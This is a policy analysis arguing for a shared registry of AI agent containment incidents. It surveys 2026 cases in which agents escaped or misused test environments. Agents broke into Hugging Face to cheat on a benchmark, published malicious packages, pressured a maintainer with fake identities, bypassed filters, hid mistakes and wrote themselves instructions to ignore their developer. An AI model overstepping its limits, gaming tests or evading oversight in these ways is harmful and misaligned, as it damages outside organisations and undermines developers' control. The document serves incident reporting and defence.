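# A shared registry for AI agent containment incidents across competing developers

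## What a containment incident is and what a shared registry would do

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act on computer systems as well as write text. Developers and testers confine agents to certain machines, networks and permissions. In 2026 agents from several companies went past those limits, and some broke into the systems of outside organisations. In a shared registry, competing developers would record what went wrong in such incidents so that the others could look for the same failures in their own tests. Software security and aviation have long had broadly similar systems. For AI there are proposals and some government channels, but no registry that developers commonly use.

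A case from July 2026 shows the gap. Anthropic was reviewing logs of its cybersecurity tests, some of them built by an outside firm, Irregular, when it found that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company discovered the break-ins on 23 and 24 July and contacted Irregular on 27 July. Irregular also ran tests for OpenAI, Meta and Google, whose models had got out through the same fault. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026). Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, but Google learned of this only at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

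After Anthropic found the fault, the other developers heard about it within days because they all used the same supplier, Irregular, which told them. Developers that were not Irregular's customers had only public statements, which gave little detail. In early August, Irregular would not say whether the fault had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google confirmed its three break-ins only after seven weeks, on 18 September, in a story that the Wall Street Journal broke (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

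A registry would not have helped before July, because neither Anthropic nor the evaluator had noticed anything to report. A fourth break-in, which Anthropic later found in another test by the same evaluator, had gone unnoticed since January. But a rival's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a different test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

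### Agents, sandboxes and limits

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) adopts the European Union's description of agents as systems that work with little human involvement "to fulfill goals rather than isolated tasks". This matters for reporting mostly because an agent's error unfolds over a long chain of reasoning, commands and file changes, whereas a chatbot's may be confined to one question and answer. The runs in which Claude broke into real systems each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

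A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions away from real systems, but it is rarely completely sealed. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had cut its test environment off from the network except for one service, which fetched software packages for the models. The models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Testers also sometimes want an opening. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some tests lose their realism without internet access, since real attackers have it. Irregular is a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or investigates its incidents. Other third-party evaluators include the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, an independent body that Anthropic has engaged to investigate its four cases.

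A containment incident is an event in which an AI agent acts outside the systems, permissions or network limits set for it, whether or not harm follows. The definition includes permissions because an agent can misuse access it was deliberately given. In a July test, AISI gave agents live internet access for downloading tools and authorised them to attack only a simulated network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and exposed a server holding attack code to the public internet. AISI had left part of the limit unstated by not telling the agents how they could use the connection, and it names this as a possible contributing cause.

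The US government has a close equivalent, the "super intelligence control incident" (the adjective is the administration's). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the guidance that defines it, which the standards institute NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued in October. In such an incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not there is an outside victim. The guidance excludes events caused mainly by an attacker, for instance one who hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. In Hoefer's example, a Claude model was asked to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model went to the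 live State Department site and, across May and August, filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Nobody had hacked the model, and the department said that its systems were never compromised.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many AI laws borrow, reserves "AI incident" for events in which harm occurred. The department processed none of the 20 applications, so the case probably wouldn't count under the OECD's definition.

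"Near miss" is a worse source of confusion. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses the term in its usual sense, for an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of chance or a later safeguard. The US federal guidance instead defines a "control near-miss" as an event that stopped short of being a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. GPT-5.6 Sol's exposed server is an example of an event that fits the two definitions differently. The setup did not work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it. It is a near miss in the usual sense, since harm was possible and none came, but it looks like a full incident under the federal definition because the agent had already crossed the boundary. Two honest reporters could therefore file the same event under different headings, and any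 count that merged their reports would be wrong.

### Vulnerability, hazard, incident

A vulnerability is a lasting flaw in a system that a person or agent can exploit. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an incident, whether or not any software is defective. An incident is an event that happens on a particular date. In Wei and Heim's account, exposing a hazard to an outside environment makes an incident possible, and the incident ends as a near miss or as harm.

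The Hugging Face escape involved a vulnerability in the strict sense. The flaw was in another company's product, and OpenAI reported it to that company and worked with it on a patch. Irregular's case was mostly a hazard. The test environment had an open route to the internet, and in one scenario the made-up target company had the same name as a real domain, a coincidence that no vendor could patch. Irregular adds that such a hazard can appear after the test is built, if someone registers a domain with the made-up name.

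Confusing a hazard with an incident leads to miscounting. Irregular wrote that its customers' disclosures all concerned one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause is not a single incident. Woodward is right under the definitions above, because one hazard produced several incidents. A registry needs to record both, since other developers want to know about the hazard and a company whose database an agent copied wants to know about the incident.

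### Four jobs for a registry

The most urgent job is to warn the affected parties. Anthropic's July report covered three organisations. The two that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the intrusion, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published. Warnings can be late even when the victim is easy to find. A Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic did not detect it until late September and told the department in early October. A coalition of technology companies and other organisations proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) in August 2026, and its draft would set deadlines, including 72 hours for notifying customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A useful warning lists the victim's systems, the dates and the traces left behind, and it can be sent to the victim alone.

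A shared registry would also let other developers check for the same flaw. Searching without a description of the flaw takes a lot of work. Anthropic first examined 141,006 test runs and missed a set that also had internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely. A developer who knew which evaluator's scenario had an open connection, and between which dates, could start with far fewer transcripts. It would not need to know whose model had got out or whom the model had attacked.

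A registry could also reveal patterns by pooling incidents, which are rare. Irregular says its incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. At that rate, a single developer will collect few examples. Hoefer argues that many records in a common format, including near misses, could show which controls fail repeatedly and which safeguards catch the failures. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database already exist, but Wei and Heim find that they lack industry participation and often the information needed to learn safety lessons. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society.

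The remaining job is to hold developers to account. After Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an outside organisation during one of Irregular's tests, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent a letter questioning the company's containment, real-time detection and rules for authorising tests with reduced safeguards. Questions like these require a named company, a timeline and some record of who decided what.

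### Why the jobs conflict

Warning and learning depend on early, frank reports, which people give more readily in confidence. But accountability depends on publication, or at least on disclosure to someone who can punish. Wei and Heim, who compared reporting systems in nine American industries, note that few systems pursue both learning and accountability. They give the example of a voluntary scheme that sends reports straight to a regulator, where people stop reporting if the regulator can fine them. Hoefer makes the same point about courts. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to establish.

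Events in 2026 fit this account. Google judged that its May break-ins did not require public disclosure. Irregular, which knew more about the common fault than any single developer, published its findings in August. It wrote that it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly, out of respect for their processes. But Google, which the same fault had affected, did not confirm its break-ins until 18 September.

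Confidentiality also limits what developers can learn, which people who argue for secret reporting tend to overlook. In July Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model. After a longer analysis, it withdrew much of that judgement. It found that its models had read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had pursued their task recklessly. It also published the transcript of the worst case so that others could build on the analysis. Developers who had received only the July version, in confidence, would have had good reason to check only their network settings. Some still defend the first reading. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) blames faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented. Outsiders can argue about this only because Anthropic published its evidence. By contrast,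 Woodward complained of Irregular's post that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

Wei and Heim's comparison points toward one answer, which is to build separate systems, each with one purpose. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, instead proposes keeping reporting mandatory, extending it to near misses, requiring independent investigation of serious cases and piloting a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for those who report early and candidly. The two approaches may be closer than they look, because most of the conflict is over disclosing names. A description of the fault can go to every developer at once, and the victim's details can go to the victim. The developer's identity is necessary for accountability but largely unnecessary for the other purposes. However, there are only a handful of frontier developers,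 the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, so their engineers could often guess who had filed an anonymous report.

### Three older systems

Proposals for an AI registry draw on three models.

- **Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)** is the public numbering system for known software flaws, and it gives each flaw one identifier. It was built for checking, since users and suppliers who share a number can be sure that they are tracking and fixing the same thing.
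- **Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs)** are bodies through which firms in one sector exchange security information. Their main job is warning, so that an attack on one member puts the rest on guard.
- **The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)** is a voluntary, confidential US scheme that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Its job is to reveal patterns, by collecting accounts of errors and close calls that the people involved might otherwise keep to themselves.

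None of them was designed to hold anyone to account; regulators and courts do that separately. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) also sets blame and enforcement aside. It describes collecting reports confidentially, notifying affected organisations and looking for recurring control failures.

### Who holds the information

No single party sees a whole containment incident. The developer has the model and usually the transcripts. The evaluator knows how the test environment was configured, and may be the only one to see the same fault across several developers. Cloud and tool suppliers see traffic and accounts. For example, when Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store of Python software, PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Victims who notice the incident know what they lost. Axios'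 *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists most of these groups among the participants the SAFE draft calls for, along with independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure.

A study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, cited by Wei and Heim, gives a rough measure of what the extra reporters add. It estimated that 91 per cent of collisions reached the regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added detail to another 7 per cent that someone else had filed.

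Governments are the hardest party to place because they have several roles. They receive incident reports, as NIST, the NSA and CISA now do under the October guidance, and may punish the conduct described in them. A government also runs tests through AISI, and agents have strayed from them. The incidents involving the visa forms and the Philadelphia tip also affected public bodies.

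## The containment incidents disclosed in 2026

Between July and October 2026, developers, testers, a government and a group of outside researchers disclosed more than a dozen cases in which AI agents had gone beyond their limits. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became public first, in July, but by then Anthropic's and Google's models had broken into other organisations without either company noticing.

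### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the break-in to 11–13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of the machines that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

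Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its security team stopped it, and on 16 July the company announced that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network, and on 20 July staff investigating it found some Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies had been working on the same incident, which OpenAI disclosed publicly on 21 July.

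OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In May, agents in training runs had begun leaving each other notes on the internal service that supplied them with software packages, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity around that time. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. The responders took the service offline, and the next day OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker, JFrog. The tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were on the internet again. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

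OpenAI (2026) said in a 28 July update to its original announcement that the models had also got into four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face, and into a few more during other evaluations. Further details took weeks to appear. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July AI executives were publicly demanding them. Companies that wanted to check their own tests for the same weakness had no better way to ask for details than in public. OpenAI promised a technical report but did not say when it would be published.

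### Four developers and one evaluator

Anthropic's three break-ins, which it disclosed on 30 July, came from six test runs in environments that Irregular had supplied. In the most serious, which spanned four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the systems of a company whose web domain happened to match the made-up target's name, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for the malicious package on PyPI. One of the 15 systems that ran the package belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The earliest of these incidents dates from April.

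OpenAI disclosed its own case involving Irregular on 4 August. One of its models broke into a real website, again because the domain matched the name of a fictional target, and used credentials it found to operate the site. Meta followed on 5 August. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta did not name the victim or say when the break-in happened, but promised a full retrospective "once we have all the facts" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*).

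Three developers named Irregular in their statements within a week. In September, Google confirmed its break-ins, which had come through the same fault, bringing the number of affected developers to four. Irregular acknowledged in its post that the incident involved "a few of our customers" but did not name them.

Models from some of these developers probably attacked the same victim. Anthropic's worst case and OpenAI's case both arose because a fictional name matched a real domain, and Irregular writes that different models targeted one such domain a limited number of times. Anyone who added up the victims in the companies' separate disclosures would probably count that organisation at least twice.

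Irregular and Anthropic also differ on how far the fault extended. Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic says each of its three incidents arose in a different fictional scenario. One scenario explains the unlucky name, but at least three must have had an open internet connection. A developer that relied on Irregular's description and checked only the one scenario would have missed both the PyPI package and the scan of 9,000 targets.

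### The AISI test and Kimi K3

AISI disclosed its incident on 4 August, the same day as OpenAI's post. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

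OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that Anthropic's agent had left in public. Neither company would have seen all of this from its own model's transcripts, which is awkward for any system in which each developer reports only on its own models. AISI, which could see all of it, briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day of the discovery, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August.

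The disclosure about Kimi K3 came from a tester, the American start-up Frontier Security, rather than from the model's developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Frontier Security announced it on 6 August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026). The model found that it could reach GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and looked there for the answers to its test. Ticong's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (2026) explains that it did not attack anyone. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download it and run a copy. Its developer would not normally have any record of what those copies do, so for models like this the tester may be the only party able to file a report.

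### The autumn disclosures

Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported on 4 September that they had found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents had been writing to the wiki. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. On 5 September, OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and said it would publish rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that existing American transparency laws would not have covered these events.

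The rules were published on 16 September along with six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarises them. Two are mainly about honesty. In one, a model in training tried to hide its mistakes and invent missing data. In the other, a model wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer's messages. The other four are containment incidents, most of them mild. A model searched public code for leaked access keys and tried to use them. Models uploaded files to public hosting sites without asking the user. Agents working together shared a workbook in the same way, despite instructions to use only local files. Agents in separate training runs exchanged notes through the package service, much as OpenAI had described in August when discussing Hugging Face.

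Google confirmed its three break-ins two days later. On 24 September, the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare statistics portal in June and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The agent had been researching the cost of public healthcare. OpenAI says that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident a hack and said that the agent had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining. Both say there is no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

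OpenAI told Australia that its model had accessed a Medicare portal 84 days after it happened, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). The government then took up to a month to tell the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and texts later revealed delays and worries in Canberra too.

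Anthropic's report of 9 October included the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the unfinished visa applications. In both cases a Claude model used a public form on a real government website. Neither looks like an intrusion, so a security team watching for break-ins might well see nothing wrong.

### How long people waited

The table lists the main cases in order of disclosure. Delays run from the event, or from the earliest one if there were several. A dash marks a detail that remains unclear.

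| Case | Event | Who noticed | Barrier that failed | Harm | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Software isolation | 41 machines compromised; four private code repositories copied | 20 July (7–9 days) | 21 July (8–10 days) |
| Anthropic, three organisations (Irregular) | From April | Anthropic, in a log review | Network setting | Credentials and database rows taken; malicious package ran on 15 systems | 27 July, two of three reached (3–4 months) | 30 July (3–4 months) |
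| OpenAI, one website (Irregular) | – | Irregular | Network setting | Website broken into | By 4 August | 4 August |
| AISI test, Anthropic and OpenAI models | 25–28 July | AISI | Scope of the task | None found | GitHub, by 4 August (up to 10 days) | 4 August (7–10 days) |
| Meta, one organisation (Irregular) | – | – | Network setting | Systems breached | – | 5 August |
| Kimi K3 | – | Frontier Security | Network setting | None beyond a spoiled test | Nobody affected | 6 August |
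| OpenAI's six incidents | From October 2025 | OpenAI | Scope of the task; separation of training runs | Files placed on public sites | – | 16 September (up to 11 months) |
| Google, three companies (Irregular) | May | Google learned in late July | Network setting | Systems breached | – | 18 September (about 4 months) |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June | OpenAI | Access limits on the portal | Non-public files accessed; no sign of patient records | After 84 days | 24 September (3–4 months) |
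| Anthropic, police tip | July | Anthropic, in late September | Scope of the task | One false tip | Early October (2–3 months) | 9 October (2–3 months) |
| Anthropic, visa forms | May and August | Anthropic | Scope of the task | 20 unfinished applications, none processed | – | 9 October (about 5 months) |

Much of the delay in disclosure came before anyone had noticed the incidents. Anthropic published six days after identifying its three break-ins, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. AISI, whose monitoring caught its incident within days, published a week after the alert. Google was slow both to notice its break-ins and to confirm them. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, which helps companies manage software vulnerabilities, told Osmonbekov that she was surprised by how slowly the developers noticed and by their lack of real-time monitoring. A registry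 can shorten only the time between noticing an incident and disclosing it. To notice incidents sooner, developers and evaluators need better monitoring.

Under OpenAI's new rules, cases ready for disclosure should become public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. However, Fried and Sabin report that complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer. A break-in at another company would therefore probably take longest to disclose, unless OpenAI chooses to issue an initial notice while it investigates.

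### Escape or misconfiguration

Irregular said its cases were not "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), and OpenAI described its Irregular case in similar terms. They are right on this narrow point, because the connection at Irregular was already open, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had to defeat a working control. AISI also denies that its agents escaped, because it had deliberately given them internet access. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery cautions against treating the summer's cases as "one escape repeated four times", since they involved distinct failures of containment, configuration and authorisation.

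Frontier Security and AISI disagreed about who was at fault in the Kimi K3 incident. Frontier Security had built its environment with Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and said it had found a leak in the sandbox. AISI called the claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users are responsible for configuring the tool. On the facts both sides accept, this was a misconfiguration much like Irregular's, because the settings allowed some outside traffic that the tester had not meant to allow.

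But a misconfiguration explains only how an agent came to be online, not what it did next. Martin noticed that Irregular's description was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's, which said that its model had gone to "extensive lengths" to publish the package on PyPI. Anthropic's three models also behaved differently from one another once they had evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early, then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. The research model stopped, but only after breaking in. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

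AISI's figures are better evidence because its models shared one set-up. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The five other models also had internet access, but none went out of bounds in their 44 combined runs. Those five may have been weaker at hacking. AISI also found that a faulty prompt sometimes made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. The open connection made the behaviour possible, and the model using it also seems to have mattered a good deal.

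Anthropic and OpenAI have moved towards attributing their containment incidents to both their models and weak security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, gives both causes for its Irregular and AISI incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that his company's incidents came from "a combination" of weak controls and fast-improving models.

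The argument over wording has lasted partly because each term assigns blame. "Misconfiguration" blames whoever set up the environment, while "escape" blames the model and therefore its developer. Meta's statement blamed Irregular outright, and Anthropic wrote of a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. For a rival developer trying to avoid the same incident, the choice of word matters less than which connection was open and what the model did after finding it.

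### What an early warning would have changed

The Irregular cases are the strongest argument for a registry, since one fault affected four competitors. A shared warning could have prevented some of these cases, but only if someone had noticed an earlier one. There was evidence to notice, because in all four of its runs against the company with the matching domain, Opus 4.7 eventually stated in its reasoning that the system was real. Anthropic's earliest cases date from April. If a monitor had caught one then and Anthropic had reported it immediately, Irregular could have closed the connection before Google's models broke into three companies in May. OpenAI and Meta gave no dates for their break-ins, so their statements don't show whether a warning in April would have reached them in time.

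By the time Anthropic noticed, in late July, there was much less to prevent. Irregular says it had resolved the issue before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July, and none of the dated break-ins in its environments happened after Anthropic's discovery. A registry would mainly have changed who heard about the incidents and when. OpenAI did not hear from Irregular until five days after Anthropic's discovery. A common record would also have helped the company with the matching domain, because several developers' models may have attacked it and each developer knew only about its own models.

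AISI's test is the clearest case in which an earlier warning might have helped. Anthropic stopped its own hacking evaluations on Thursday 23 July, and by Friday it knew that Mythos 5 had published malicious code on the real internet. AISI began evaluating the same model on Saturday, with some of the model's safeguards switched off and with access to the internet. Anthropic notified Irregular and the victims on Monday 27 July, but AISI's agents kept running until Tuesday. A warning on Friday to everyone testing Mythos 5 might have led AISI to postpone its test, and a warning on Monday might have led it to end the test early.

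AISI might have gone ahead even if a registry had existed, since the Hugging Face case had been public for four days when it began, and it admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic also had little need for a registry to reach the organisations testing its unreleased or less-guarded models, since it gives them access itself. A registry would have been more useful for GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI was testing in the same exercise, because OpenAI had no way of knowing what Anthropic had found that Friday.

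A registry would have done little to help Hugging Face. OpenAI reported a flaw in the package service to JFrog on 6 July, through the normal channel for software flaws, but its agents got out through a different flaw two days later. No other company could have warned OpenAI about that second flaw, because nobody knew of it. The warnings that mattered were internal, and OpenAI's staff had received several. A registry might have helped a little if it had let Hugging Face send the traces of the attack to every developer on 16 July. OpenAI might then have recognised its own server or the stolen credentials before 20 July. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but on 19 July agents were still extending their control over OpenAI's internal systems.

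Warnings may be easiest to share when a fault has done no damage. Frontier Security's finding about Kimi K3 gave every user of Inspect a reason to check which outside addresses their settings allowed, regardless of who was to blame. Anthropic's August review found various misconfigurations in its own sandboxes that models had used without compromising anything outside them. Other developers may well have made some of the same mistakes, and checking would take little effort.

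The Medicare, police and visa cases offer rivals less to check, because each depended on one agent's handling of one website. The Australian government and the Philadelphia police needed prompt notice from a single company, which a notification deadline could secure without any sharing between competitors. In the visa case, Anthropic itself most needed an early warning, because its model had filed applications in May and filed more in August.

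## What counts as one incident and what a record must contain

By late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that an outside evaluator would consider a problem, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. The episodes ranged from failed attempts to get round a monitor to hijacked websites. Most had caused no known harm, and some came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. There are so many partly because developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, and at that scale even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a lot of episodes. Few rivals would have time to read reports of them all, and many of the reports would repeat one another. A registry therefore needs a threshold for what to accept and a rule for what counts as one incident.

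The total depends heavily on the counting rule. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's agents hit a United Nations trade data site more than 16,000 times between April and June, and got around a filter meant to block them. A registry could count that as one incident or more than 16,000. In its July test, AISI counted 19 actions across ten runs. Anthropic counts its break-ins through Irregular's environments as four incidents, although they came from seven runs, because four of the runs attacked the same company.

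### Three possible thresholds

A registry that accepted only incidents with actual harm would have few records, most of them serious. It would include the Hugging Face attack and the malicious package that Mythos 5 got onto PyPI. But it would leave out AISI's test, because the maintainer refused the same model's malicious code. The PyPI and AISI cases differ mostly in whether somebody stopped the model. Harm also takes time to establish, and other developers could be checking their test environments during that time.

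The threshold could instead be any crossing of a set boundary, with or without harm. That would include AISI's test, Kimi K3's visit to GitHub and the visa applications, along with some mild cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to bypass limits in its web-fetching tool, and bypassing restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Anthropic considers these much less severe than its models' break-ins. They still seem worth a short record, because any developer with a similar tool can test for the same workaround.

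A boundary threshold works only if somebody has set a clear boundary. In the four Irregular cases, Anthropic found that none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Opus 4.7 concluded that a real company was a legitimate target because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that its agent had broken no rule. The registry should therefore judge the event by the limit the testers intended and separately record what they told the agent.

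An escape attempt in a staged test belongs in the test results, and counts as a containment incident only if the agent also gets past the outer boundary that protects real systems. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to get out of its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of tests, but Anthropic had designed those tasks so that the model could not solve them without escaping.

Even with a sensible exception, a boundary threshold misses the attempts that a safeguard stops. Anthropic has since built a classifier that looks for agents aggressively probing a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Other developers would benefit from knowing what the agent had tried, but the attempt would not count as an incident because the agent crossed no boundary. The threshold would also miss an open connection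 that no agent had used yet, which is what Irregular's customers needed to hear about in the spring.

Including near misses would catch both, but it would also bring in many more reports and make them less consistent. Aviation has had this problem for years. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which merges accident records from many countries, notes that each source has its own inclusion rule and that some include events much less serious than accidents. The mix of recorded events therefore varies between sources regardless of what happened in the air.

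A boundary crossing is probably the best threshold for an individual record, though legal thresholds are a separate matter. Developers could report near misses grouped by flaw, with a running count of attempts. A developer whose agents had tried to exploit the same flaw 3,000 times would then file one record and update the count.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The closest thing to a working example is the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), a public catalogue that appeared in September 2026. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, press reports and legal records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. Every record needed a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation from it. The team set aside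 another 52 leads without this support. A second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the original labels, so the check does not show how often two people working separately would agree.

In AIR, several reports of one event make one record, and so does a campaign with many victims. A flaw and its later exploitation get separate records only if the exploitation has its own source and raises its own question about harm. Rules like these would considerably reduce the tens of thousands of episodes. It is less clear how they apply to the mistake by Irregular, a supplier. By the companies' own counts, that mistake led to nine break-ins by four developers' models: four by Anthropic's, three by Google's and one each by OpenAI's and Meta's. A curator could justify one record for the mistake, four for the developers or nine for the break-ins. Linking one record for the mistake to nine for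 the break-ins would make that choice unnecessary, regardless of who assigns the record numbers.

AIR also has separate labels for who acted, how the event came to light and whether anyone suffered harm. The first distinguishes an agent that did something itself from one that was the target of an attack, and from a person who acted on an AI's output. The harm label separates cases such as the following two. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented any harm to a customer. Kumar and colleagues label the Replit case as realised harm and the Copilot case as a demonstration.

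Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24 per cent) involved realised harm. That share depends heavily on who publishes, so it doesn't measure the chance that an agent's failure hurts someone. Across the whole catalogue, 202 records came from attacks seen in real use or from failures with no attacker, and 179 of those involved harm. The other 285 came from researchers reporting or demonstrating a flaw, and only five of those involved harm. Without the researchers' reports, harmful records would have made up 89 per cent of the catalogue instead of 38, with no change in how any agent behaved.

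We also can't calculate a failure rate, because no one knows how many agents ran without trouble. Even a single source can change the percentages. When Kumar and colleagues removed the website that supplied the most records, the 24 per cent rose to 31. When they removed the ten largest sources, it rose to 40.

The same problem distorts comparisons within the catalogue. Realised harm appears in 8 per cent of records about assistants and 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous agents. This gap is weaker evidence that autonomy is dangerous than it looks, because most of the records about assistants are researchers' findings, whereas many of those about autonomous agents are real events. Adjusting for this difference across the full catalogue changed the figures to 42 and 45 per cent, although some of the groups behind them were tiny.

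AIR's 92 failures with no adversary are the most relevant to containment, since most of the agents in the 2026 incidents went past their limits without an attacker's help. Harm occurred in 87 of them, but this is not a failure rate either, because a failure without an attacker is more likely to become public if it breaks something. Kumar and colleagues compared the 92 records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every test case relied on instructions planted by an attacker. This leaves a gap in testing. An agent could pass every case and still break into a stranger's website because its own task seemed to call for it.

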